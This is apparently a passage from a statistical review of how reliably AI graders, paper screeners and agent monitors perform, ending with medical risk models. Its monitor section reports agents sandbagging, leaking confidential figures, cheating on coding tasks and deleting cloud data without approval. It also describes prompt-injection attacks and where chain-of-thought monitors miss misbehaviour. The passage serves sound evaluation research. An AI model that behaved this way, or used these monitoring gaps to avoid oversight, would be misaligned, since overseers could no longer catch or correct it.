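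QWK also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the person had given 60 answers a mark of 1, 20 a mark of 0 and 20 a mark of 2, the same 20 one-mark errors would produce a QWK of 0.75 instead of 0.88. Two questions can therefore have different QWKs even if the grader makes the same number of one-mark errors on both.

### Ten short-answer questions

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's answers to the same ten questions, five on science and five on reading. Each result is the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, between human marks and the marks of one model, trained or prompted in one way, on one question. The best results from prompting alone came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so the analysis is a poor guide to current models.

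The analysis first applies Fisher's transformation, which stretches the top of the scale much as the logit does for rates:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\kappa_w}{1-\kappa_w}$$

A QWK of 0.5 becomes 0.55, 0.8 becomes 1.10 and 0.9 becomes 1.47. A mixed-effects model then splits each $z$ into parts:

$$z = \mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol\beta + u_{\text{study, item}} + u_{\text{model, item}} + u_{\text{training, item}} + \varepsilon$$

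The first term is an ordinary meta-regression on measured features, such as the model's size and whether the question tests reading. The three $u$ terms allow each study, model and training method to do better on some questions than on others. All results share the same residual variance instead of having their own sampling variances, but this probably matters little because every question's test set has 295 to 599 answers.

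Agreement was lower on the reading questions by 0.21 on the $z$ scale, so a grader with a QWK of 0.78 on science would have a QWK of about 0.68 on reading. Hardy also reports that agreement was 0.37 lower for GPT-style models than for encoders, an older type of language model. But that figure comes from a difference of 0.39 on the $z$ scale, which would lower a QWK of 0.78 by only about 0.20. Another version of the statistical model estimated a much smaller gap, with an interval that included zero.

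Questions that people found easy to mark were not reliably easier for the models. One reading question asked for a character trait of a girl called Rose and a supporting detail from the story. Human markers agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.968, the highest for any question, but the best model reached only 0.734 and GPT-4 0.495. The models often accepted passing emotions or actions, such as "frustrated" or "helping", as character traits.

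Across all ten questions, the estimated effect of human agreement on model agreement was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Ten questions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, however many results there are for each. Still, developers should not assume that an AI grader will be reliable wherever human markers tend to agree.

Hardy recommends reporting results for each question and a measure of their instability, but the main results include neither $\tau^2$ nor a prediction interval. The published figures are enough to estimate a rough interval. The measured features explain 23.5% of the variance in $z$, and the random effects explain another 64%. The remaining 12.5% corresponds to a residual standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.12, so the random effects must have a standard deviation of about 0.23 to 0.27.

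The estimated QWK is 0.78 for an encoder with a common type of tokeniser on a science question. The random effects alone give a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for a new combination of study, model, training method and question. Adding the uncertainty in the 0.78 estimate widens the range to about 0.3 to 0.94.

### Sixty-five studies of essay scoring

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. GPT-4 was the most common model, used in 32 studies, followed by GPT-3.5 in 22. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies where the reviewers recorded it, and correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 in 22 others. The review gives no pooled mean, $\tau^2$ or prediction interval.

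The reviewers decided against pooling the results because the studies used different measures and reported them in different ways. Some gave only their best result, while others gave an average or a range over many prompts, so a mean of these figures would partly reflect reporting habits. Correlations are a further problem because a grader that always gives one mark too few correlates perfectly with the human marks but never matches them.

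It was reasonable not to pool the results, but a range from lowest to highest is a weak substitute for a prediction interval. The range tends to widen as studies are added, includes sampling noise, and does not show how often agreement is very low. Agreement also varies within studies. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across models, prompts and datasets.

Many of the reported values fall below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring. Li and colleagues suggest limiting a future meta-analysis to studies that use the same standard essay collections. That would make pooling easier, but agreement tended to be higher on those collections than on classroom essays, so the pooled figure would probably overstate the agreement a teacher would see.

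### Screening papers for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question under rules fixed in advance. Reviewers may start with thousands of titles and abstracts and discard those that are clearly irrelevant. If an AI screener keeps an irrelevant paper (a false alarm), someone wastes a few minutes on it, but if it discards a relevant one, nobody reads it and the review's conclusion may change. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* therefore argues for prioritising the catch rate, here the share of relevant papers that the screener keeps.

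Oami, Okada and Nakada (2025), in *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, tested four models released in 2024 on five clinical questions about sepsis. Human reviewers had ultimately included 41 papers, between 4 and 17 per question. Oami and colleagues pooled the results with a random-effects model but judged the spread between questions by eye. The prediction intervals below are recalculated from the paper's counts with the Higgins formula.

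| Model | Relevant papers kept (of 41) | Pooled catch rate and confidence interval (%) | Prediction interval (%) | Pooled false-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 85 (67 to 94) | 53 to 96 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 88 (72 to 96) | 56 to 98 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 | 94 (81 to 98) | 66 to 99 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 94 (81 to 98) | 66 to 99 | 20 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed none of the 41 relevant papers. Their catch rate is reported as 94% instead of 100% only because of the usual 0.5 correction for perfect scores. Treating the 41 papers as one sample gives an exact 95% lower bound of 93%, well above the published interval's lower limit of 81%, but this assumes that the screener is equally good on all five questions.

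The estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero for all four models, so the prediction intervals are wide only because the pooled means are uncertain. With 4 to 17 papers per question, even large differences between questions could be indistinguishable from noise. In a second analysis, which counted all 252 papers that the human reviewers had kept after reading titles and abstracts, GPT-4o's pooled catch rate was 75% (confidence interval 54% to 88%). That interval implies a $\tau^2$ of about 0.9 and a prediction interval from roughly 10% to 99%.

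Results from another medical field vary about as much. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to screen papers for six reviews, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to settle disagreements. The pooled catch rate was 87% and the pooled specificity 96%. In individual reviews, the catch rate ranged from 69% (18 of 26 papers) to 100% (11 of 11). The study reports $I^2$ but no prediction interval. Its counts imply a $\tau^2$ of about 0.38 and a prediction interval for the catch rate from about 43% to 98%.

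*Evaluating large language models for title/abstract screening*, a broader meta-analysis by Kim, Rickard and colleagues, covers studies found in mid-2024, mostly of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and smaller language models. Its estimated catch rate is 81% (confidence interval 62% to 92%), and its estimated false-alarm rate is 11%. Its $I^2$ is between 91.6% and 99.7% by one method and between 2.5% and 3.5% by another. These figures don't show how much catch rates differ across studies, and they are not enough to calculate a prediction interval.

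### What a standard deviation of 17 points describes

Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, ran 515 prompts on three open-weight models from 2024. Each combination of prompt and model screened both titles and abstracts for four medical reviews, for a total of 12,360 runs. Mean recall (the catch rate) was 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points.

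Most of the variation behind those 17 points comes from differences within each review, such as the prompt, the model, and whether it was given titles or abstracts, so they don't measure the spread between clinical questions. The mean recall for the four reviews was 82.5%, 82.6%, 82.7% and 86.4%, a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. Treating these means as exact gives a prediction interval of about 74% to 93% for a fifth review. That interval is for the average over all prompts and models, whereas a user chooses one of each.

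Recall depends heavily on the prompt. The prompt with the highest recall was just "You are a world-class clinical researcher", with no screening criteria. With it, the screener kept 98.8% of relevant papers but also 91% of irrelevant ones. The prompt with the best balance of recall and precision stated the criteria, and with it the screener kept 72.2% of relevant papers and 34% of irrelevant ones. Much of the spread in recall therefore reflects how readily a prompt leads the screener to keep papers. The bivariate model described earlier could separate this effect from real differences in skill.

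The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The four reviews included 23, 17, 11 and 10 papers, so all 12,360 runs tested recall on the same 61 relevant papers.

### Several results from one study

Nearly all these syntheses include several results from the same study. The 14 papers in Kim and colleagues' synthesis supplied 33 results, according to *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), and in one of those papers four models screened the same 44,055 abstracts. Results from one study share its abstracts, its human labels and often its prompt, so they tend to be high or low together, but a standard random-effects model treats them as independent.

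A multilevel model adds a term for the study. If $y_{ij}$ is result $i$ from study $j$, then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij}, \qquad b_j \sim N(0,\tau_b^2), \qquad c_{ij} \sim N(0,\tau_c^2)$$

where $b_j$ moves all of a study's results together, $c_{ij}$ is specific to one result and $e_{ij}$ is sampling noise.

Suppose ten studies report nine results each, with $\tau_b^2$ = 0.8, $\tau_c^2$ = 0.2 and negligible noise. Treating the 90 results as independent gives the pooled mean a standard error of $\sqrt{1/90}$, or 0.11. The correct figure is $\sqrt{0.8/10 + 0.2/90}$, or 0.29, so the 90 results give the mean about the same precision as 12 independent results would. The prediction interval also widens, because its degrees of freedom should be based on the number of studies. For a pooled catch rate of 88%, the interval's lower limit falls from about 50% to 40%.

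In Hardy's data, the same ten questions appear in every study and some models appear in several, so the random effects have to be crossed rather than nested. The choice of structure changed the conclusion about model size. Larger models marked significantly worse than smaller ones in the simplest version of the analysis, but slightly better once the analysis separated the effects of study, model and training method.

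Robust variance estimation deals with dependence without modelling it. The analyst calculates a weighted mean as usual and then bases its standard error on each study's combined error:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sum_j\left(\sum_i w_{ij}(y_{ij}-\hat\mu)\right)^2}{\left(\sum_j\sum_i w_{ij}\right)^2}$$

*Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection* pools six reviews of AI cancer detection that drew on overlapping studies. It adds up the deviations of each study's results from the pooled mean before squaring the total, so errors in the same direction count fully. If all nine results from a study lie equally far above the mean, squaring the sum of their deviations gives nine times as much as squaring each deviation separately and adding the squares.

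The method works best with dozens of studies and needs a correction when there are only a few. Because it protects only the confidence interval for the mean, someone who wants to predict reliability in a new domain still needs the multilevel model to estimate $\tau_b^2$ and $\tau_c^2$.

### Results that never appear

Publication bias arises when researchers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones. It raises the pooled mean and can shrink $\tau^2$ by removing the low end of the distribution. The prediction interval then becomes too high and too narrow, and the missing results are likely to come from the domains where the evaluator fails.

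Hardy found direct signs of selective reporting. Of the 75 papers that tested language models on the ten questions, Hardy excluded 65 because they left out QWK, some of the questions, or both. The papers that reported only some questions all left out the ones on which models scored low in fuller studies. A meta-analysis of the reported results would therefore have made the graders look better and more consistent than they were.

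Reporting only the best of several attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on a review with 40 relevant papers, and each prompt has a true catch rate of 85%. If their errors are independent, the highest measured catch rate will average about 93%.

Tuning a prompt on the test data also inflates measured performance. Dai and colleagues read the papers their system had missed, revised the prompt and ran it three times, keeping any paper it accepted at least once. The pooled catch rate rose from 87% to 98%, but they measured it on the same six reviews they had used to revise the prompt. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 such tests from 229 studies. In 99.8% of them, the researchers did not report setting the test data aside before adjusting their prompts.

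Requiring results for every domain on a fixed list guards against selective reporting better than a funnel plot does. Hardy, for example, accepted only studies that covered all ten questions. A funnel plot, a common check for publication bias, shows each result against its precision and may reveal a gap where small, unfavourable studies should be. It is of little use here because real differences between domains can also make it lopsided, and it can miss the omission of hard questions, which affects large and small studies alike.

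### Newer models

The pooled screening figures all come from models released in 2024 or earlier, but newer models have not clearly made screening more dependable. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) compared eight new models with seven older ones using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect screening. The average rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, and scores still differed more between reviews than between models. At least in software engineering, a developer would learn more by testing one model on several reviews than several models on one.

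Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, report a better result for a group of open-weight models, which kept every relevant paper in a test set while cutting the human workload by about 90%. However, they chose that combination because it had perfect recall on the same test set. They then used it to screen another 40,981 records. It flagged 4,165, and people confirmed 1,767 of these as relevant.

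A check of 500 of the 36,816 discarded records found two relevant papers. At that rate, the models would have discarded about 147 relevant papers, making their recall on the new records about 92% rather than 100%. The 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 77% to 99%, because the sample contained only two misses.

For short-answer marking, the evidence on newer models is less discouraging. In *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI*, a preliminary review of 107 studies, Li, Kurimchak and colleagues (2026) conclude that prompted LLMs are reaching parity with older transformer-based methods. Only 11.2% of the studies tested whether marking was fair to different groups of students, so the rest could have missed a grader that does well on average but marks one group's work badly.

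### When the human labels are the problem

In a 2020 trial cited by Adam and colleagues, people screening abstracts alone caught 86.6% of the relevant ones, while pairs caught 97.5%. The AI models also caught 86.6% on average across the runs in which they screened abstracts, but they kept 69% of irrelevant papers, compared with about 21% for people working alone.

The human decision used as the gold label can matter as much as the model. In the sepsis study, GPT-4o's pooled catch rate was 85% for papers in the final review, but 75% for papers that people had kept after reading only the abstracts. For the thoracic surgery reviews, the rates were 87% and 73%. People keep doubtful papers at the abstract stage and reject many of them later, so some of the screener's apparent misses against abstract-stage labels are harmless. Meta-analyses should therefore pool catch rates separately for each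 kind of label, because mixing them will inflate $\tau^2$.

Li and colleagues point out that disagreement between human raters may explain some of the low agreement on essays. But human markers agreed almost perfectly on the question about Rose's character, so GPT-4's QWK of 0.495 on that question must be mostly due to the model or the way researchers used it.

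## Tests of monitors that oversee AI agents

Graders and screeners judge finished work, but a monitor may have to stop an AI agent before it deletes a file or sends a message. Testers run these monitors in several simulated environments, each with its own tasks and tools, and average the results.

### OpenAI's monitorability suite

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They test whether a monitor can tell what a model did, mainly from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A low score can result from the model omitting something important from its reasoning or from the monitor misreading that reasoning.

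The suite has three types of evaluation:

- Intervention evaluations change the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask whether the model did something that a grader can check, such as cheating on a coding task.

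The main measure is g-mean-squared, the catch rate times the true-negative rate (specificity):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{catch rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

In the safety example from the first section, judge A scores 0.76 × 0.855 = 0.65 and judge B scores 0.52. A monitor that flags a random share $q$ of cases scores $q(1-q)$. This is 0.25, the usual figure for chance, when it flags half of them, but only 0.09 when it flags 10% and 0 when it flags everything. A score below 0.25 can therefore come from an informative monitor that flags far too many or too few cases.

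Like balanced accuracy, the measure treats missed dangerous actions and false alarms alike. A monitor with a catch rate of 95% and a specificity of 60% scores 0.57. A monitor with a catch rate of 60% and a specificity of 95% gets the same score, although it misses eight times as many dangerous actions.

### How the average is formed

Intervention evaluations are the hardest to score because nobody can observe whether a hint caused a particular answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that the monitor is meant to detect answers that occur with the hint and would not have occurred without it.

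The suite estimates this by running each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without. The total effect is 60 points, so the hint accounts for at least 60/80, or 75%, of the hinted answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related score:

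$$\text{credit} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of hinted answers flagged}}{R_{\text{effect}}},\ 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{effect}} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of hinted answers with and without the hint. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers gets a credit of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. A monitor that flags 75% of them gets full credit, no matter which ones.

Weak hints make it too easy for a monitor to score well. If a hint raises the rate from 30% to 33%, $R_{\text{effect}}$ is 1/11, so a monitor that flags one run in 11 at random gets full credit for catching the hint's influence. Its specificity would be 10/11, giving it a g-mean-squared of 0.91.

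Some apparent effects are also noise. The original method kept every problem with a measured effect above zero, but about half of the problems with no true effect would meet that criterion by chance. If 900 of 1,000 problems had no true effect, about 450 of them would be kept, outnumbering the 100 with a true effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a correction for this and released most of the suite's datasets.

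The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to choose problems, keeping those where the effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It then calculates the score from the other 12 runs, so a lucky result in the 18 selection runs cannot inflate the score.

The new method changed the conclusion of one evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run because the model's tendency to sandbag had nearly disappeared, leaving the monitor little to find. From about step 600 onward, too few problems qualify under the new method to report a score.

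With this correction, the score captures strong influences but provides little information about weak ones. If a model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 18 runs without the hint, it must do so in at least 12 of 18 with the hint for the problem to qualify.

Guan and colleagues leave out intervention results where fewer than 10% of problems show an effect, and other results with fewer than three positive cases. Three is a very low minimum, because even if a monitor catches all three, its miss rate could be as high as 63% by the exact formula behind the rule of three. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a 5% cut-off for interventions, so its averages may include results that Guan and colleagues would leave out.

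These exclusions can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each score 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in another, and the first also scores 0.3 in a third, where the second misbehaves too rarely to get a score. The first model's average is then 0.67 and the second's is 0.85, even though they scored the same in the first two environments. A fair comparison would use only environments where both models have scores.

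### Environments that depart from the average

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable", but monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One such result would barely change an average over 24 environments. If 23 scored 0.80 and one scored 0.05, the mean would be 0.77.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average score was lower than Sol's for most reasoning lengths when the monitor could read only the chain of thought, but higher when it could see only actions and final outputs. The monitor was Sol itself, which may be better at reading its own style of reasoning.

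Much of the first difference arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter. In three environments, including ShadeArena, where agents have a harmful side task, the difference largely disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long. It remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that include a patient's opinion. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. Comparing reasoning of equal length helps explain the decline, but the medium-effort result is a better guide to performance in deployment, because someone deploying the model sets its reasoning effort, not the length of its reasoning.

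Astra's higher average for actions and outputs had several causes:

| Environment | Why Astra scored higher |
|---|---|
| Health questions with a patient's opinion; encoded science questions | Its answers more often acknowledged the influence being tested |
| ShadeArena | Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra's leaks were more conspicuous |
| Confirmation before risky actions | GPT-5.6 Sol's lower catch rate rested on two misses |
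| Impossible coding tasks | The monitor raised more false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol |

The model had become more open only in the first row, but an average across these environments would count all four as improvements in monitorability.

### What the scores do not establish

Even a precise score on hints may poorly predict how well a monitor detects sabotage. A model that readily mentions a professor's suggestion in its reasoning might not mention a plan to disable a safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that nobody knows how well results on harmless behaviour predict real failures. It still considers the tests useful because well-behaved models provide few examples of misbehaviour to detect.

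The different types of evaluation may not measure the same ability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of them on 12 models and compared the scores with how well each model followed instructions about its reasoning, and the relationship differed between evaluations. The paper reports only the catch rate for process evaluations, so a monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score on them.

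*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures even when a model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. It used a score that requires the reasoning to be monitorable only in those cases. The paper tested the hope that monitoring will work where it matters most, because a model cannot do a hard task without writing out its reasoning.

The gold labels can also be wrong. A coding task labelled impossible may have an honest solution, and the test would then count honest work as cheating. OpenAI read the misses in the environment about confirming risky actions and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example over which file operation required approval. The new filtering method deals with noise in the intervention evaluations, but it cannot correct labels or make a test more realistic.

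### Eight methods and no overall winner

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared eight ways of analysing written reasoning on nine tasks, such as predicting whether a model is about to stop thinking. Four used GPT-5.2 to read the reasoning. Three were probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, and one was a classifier based on word frequencies.

No method led on every task. On the seven tasks scored by g-mean-squared, the probes and the word-frequency classifier averaged higher than the GPT-5.2 monitors when tested on unfamiliar kinds of data. But Ivanova and colleagues deliberately favoured tasks on which monitors like GPT-5.2 do badly, which explains at least part of that lead.

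The error bars show one standard error of the mean over seven tasks. If noise within tasks is small, a 95% prediction interval for a new task would extend about seven times as far from the mean as those bars.

The task of predicting when a model will stop also shows how g-mean-squared can mislead. One version of the GPT-5.2 monitor answered yes in every case and so scored zero, although half the cases were positive. Versions that gave a confidence rating could rank cases slightly better than chance on familiar data, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.62, so the monitor's problem was partly its threshold for answering yes. The probes had an AUC above 0.90 even on unfamiliar data, so their advantage also came from much better information.

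### Using a content filter on agent actions

Developers may want to reuse an existing safety filter to oversee AI agents. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on two sets of cases.

| Test set | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated agent actions | 85% | 9% | 0.77 |
| AgentDojo | 54% | 10% | 0.49 |

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads. The false-alarm rates are nearly equal, so a different threshold is unlikely to explain the 31-point difference in catch rates.

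Both samples are small. The curated set has 60 actions, and the AgentDojo figure comes from 35 attacker goals, so its 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 70%. If half the curated actions were violations, the 31-point difference would be nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The two sets also differ in their inputs, since the curated cases are tool calls and the AgentDojo cases are bare instructions. Some of those instructions look harmless unless one knows that an attacker wrote them. For example, sending a file can be fine if the user asked for it but a violation if the instruction came from a web page.

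Ray tested whether monitors account for the source of an instruction, using 123 pairs of identical actions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rated the action as riskier when the instruction came from untrusted text in 116 pairs, with 6 ties. A 3-billion-parameter version did so in 15 pairs, with 108 ties, and the smallest version did so in none. A monitor for agents therefore needs information about where an instruction came from and must be capable enough to use it.

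### Dangerous cases are rare

OpenAI estimated how often Astra misbehaves by giving it 54,218 past internal coding tasks while another model simulated its tools' responses. The monitor flagged 34 tasks for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. At that rate, collecting 100 serious cases would take about 160,000 tasks, and collecting enough for each of several domains would take far more.

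The 34 flags also don't measure how many serious cases the monitor missed. If it had caught only half of them, another 34 would remain among the unflagged tasks. A person who checked 500 unflagged tasks at random would have a 73% chance of finding none of the missed cases.

False alarms are a problem at this scale too. An overseer with Llama Guard's detection and false-alarm rates on the curated actions would catch about 29 of 34 serious cases but also flag nearly 4,900 harmless tasks. Only one flag in 170 would be correct, despite a g-mean-squared of 0.77.

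Testers therefore build most of their dangerous cases. This gives them enough examples to measure a catch rate, but it weakens the assumption that the test cases are exchangeable with real ones, because designers choose what to build and real misbehaviour may take other forms. A prediction interval based on 24 constructed environments is best read as a forecast for a 25th built by the same designers. The catch rate on naturally occurring cases is worth estimating separately, even when there are few of them.

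A shortage of known violations also limits how low a miss rate an overseer can usefully target. Ray used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of known violations so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. The method needs at least 19 known violations for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, it can meet the target only by blocking everything.

That happened with all 23 judges at the 5% target, because each half of the AgentDojo data had only 17 or 18 violations. At a 10% target, one judge, Gemma 2 9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The benchmark's four suites have 5 to 14 violations each, which is too few to set a separate threshold for any suite at the 5% target.

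### The overseer changes what the agent does

An agent may try something else after an overseer blocks it, and a test on stored transcripts can't capture this. Ray therefore also ran an agent on AgentDojo with and without an overseer. The table gives the number of successful attacks in each suite.

| Suite | Runs | No overseer | 7B overseer | 3B overseer | Calls blocked by 7B | Calls blocked by 3B |
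|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 32% | 91% |
| Slack | 105 | 25 | 11 | 3 | 35% | 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0% | 62% |
| Workspace | 560 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 85% |
| All | 949 | 45 | 30 | 4 | 12% | 78% |

In the pooled figures, the 7B overseer appears to have prevented a third of attacks, but nearly all of that reduction came from Slack, and the overseer never intervened on Travel. The 3B overseer prevented most attacks in every suite that had any, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On Workspace, where no attack succeeded, it cut the share of tasks completed from 26% to 16%.

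Workspace also supplies 59% of the runs, so the overall attack success rate understates the danger in the other three suites. Without an overseer, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of all runs but in 11.6% of runs in those three suites.

In a second experiment, Ray matched 389 runs by task and attack. With the 7B overseer, 29 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 22 only when it was on. Ray takes those 22 as proof that blocking can redirect an agent into a different attack, but some of them may be due to chance. With no overseer, the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 when the same three suites were run again. On Travel, the number rose from 8 to 9 with an overseer that blocked nothing. Repeating each condition several times would separate the effect of blocking from variation between runs.

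## Medical tests and risk models: using the spread to decide on deployment

Medical tests and risk models, like AI evaluators, may work better in some places than in others. A test usually gives a yes-or-no result, while a risk model combines facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, into a probability of disease or death. Medical researchers use random-effects models to pool results from many hospitals, and they have developed ways to decide from the spread between hospitals where a test is worth using.

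### Good averages with wide prediction intervals

A risk model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. A simple check is the E/O ratio, which is the number of cases expected from the model's predictions divided by the number observed. The ideal value is 1.

Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, discuss a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Researchers had tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The pooled ratio of expected to observed cases (E/O) was 1.02, close to the ideal value of 1, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32. But the 95% prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72, which corresponds to predicting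 between 38 and 272 cases for every 100 that occur. The model was also often only moderately good at telling patients with clots from those without, and Riley, Ensor and colleagues consider it inadequate without improvements.

Differences between sites do not always rule a model out. The same paper examines QRISK2, which predicts heart disease and stroke, in 364 British general practices. The pooled AUC was 0.83 and the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. The model would rank patients reasonably well anywhere in that range, despite the high $I^2$ of 81%.

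With hundreds of sites, a funnel plot can show which ones need investigation. About 18 of the 364 practices would fall outside the 95% limits by chance alone, so an outlying result is only a reason to look more closely.

A good average can also hide errors that cancel out. The Framingham score, an older model of heart risk, predicted 103 events for every 100 that occurred among 1.1 million women. It overestimated the risk for women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for those aged 70 to 74.

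Tests with a yes-or-no result vary just as much. In *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies*, Riley, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) pooled 11 studies that used ear thermometers to check 2,323 children for fever. All the studies used the same brand of ear thermometer, a 38 °C threshold and a rectal thermometer as the reference. Even so, the ear thermometer detected 7 of 27 fevers in one study and 57 of 59 in another.

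Its pooled sensitivity was 65%, with a prediction interval from 21% to 94%. Specificity was much steadier, at 98% with an interval from 89% to 100%. The chance that both would exceed 80% in a new population was only 0.19, almost entirely because of the low sensitivity.

A positive reading was still informative, since about 97% of children who had one had a fever. The probability that this figure would be at least 95% in a new population was 0.78. However, about half the children in these studies had a fever. If only 2% did, the pooled sensitivity and specificity imply that only 40% of positive readings would be correct.

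### Why one successful validation is not enough

Medical researchers call a test of a model on new patients an external validation, and papers often describe a model that passes as "validated". Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue against using the word this way. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time, so one good result shows only how well the model performed in that place and period.

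In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model separated malignant from benign tumours better at the cancer centres.

Differences in measurement can make a model look better than it is. One AI model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images from similar patients, taken on similar scanners and in similar circumstances, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently relied on clues such as the type of scanner, which would not predict fractures in the same way at another hospital. An AI judge could similarly learn to identify a benchmark's bad answers by their formatting.

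EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated the death rate in Britain and Ireland by a growing margin. In 2001 it predicted a rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so someone who monitored only its AUC would have missed the problem.

Van Calster and colleagues say that a model's success in dozens of varied locations is important and reassuring but still cannot guarantee success in the next one. A hospital can make a sensible decision without a guarantee. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, agree that no model is ever completely validated, and add that each success in a new setting makes success in untested ones more likely. A prediction interval expresses this as a range of likely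 performance in a new setting, which is more useful than a label of "validated" or "not validated".

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test before a hospital adopts a model, followed by monitoring and updates. Monitoring can be hard to interpret because a successful model changes the outcomes it predicts. If doctors treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, some of the predicted deaths won't happen, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk.

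Poor reporting makes these problems hard to see. A review of 78 validation studies published in 2010, which Riley, Ensor and colleagues cite, found that 68% did not report whether they had checked calibration. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, explain TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for studies with data from several clusters, such as hospitals, countries or earlier studies. It asks authors to

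- describe each cluster's patients, dates, number of events and missing data;
- identify differences from the original data in how researchers defined and measured the outcome and the predictors;
- report performance with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each cluster;
- explain how they measured the differences in performance between clusters, and report the results;
- report any updates to the model and how it performed afterwards, overall and for each cluster;
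- discuss how well the model would apply in other settings and populations.

TRIPOD-Cluster covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one. A paper could meet every item on the checklist even if its model fails in half of the hospitals studied, but readers would be able to identify those hospitals.

### Holding out a whole hospital

Internal-external cross-validation tests a risk model in several hospitals while using nearly all the data to build it. Researchers build the model from all the hospitals but one and test it on the one left out. They repeat this for every hospital and pool the results with a random-effects model. They build the final risk model from all the data.

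*Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery*, a recent example, divided Norwegian patients into four health regions and a group of private hospitals, built each model five times, and pooled the five sets of results with the Hartung–Knapp correction.

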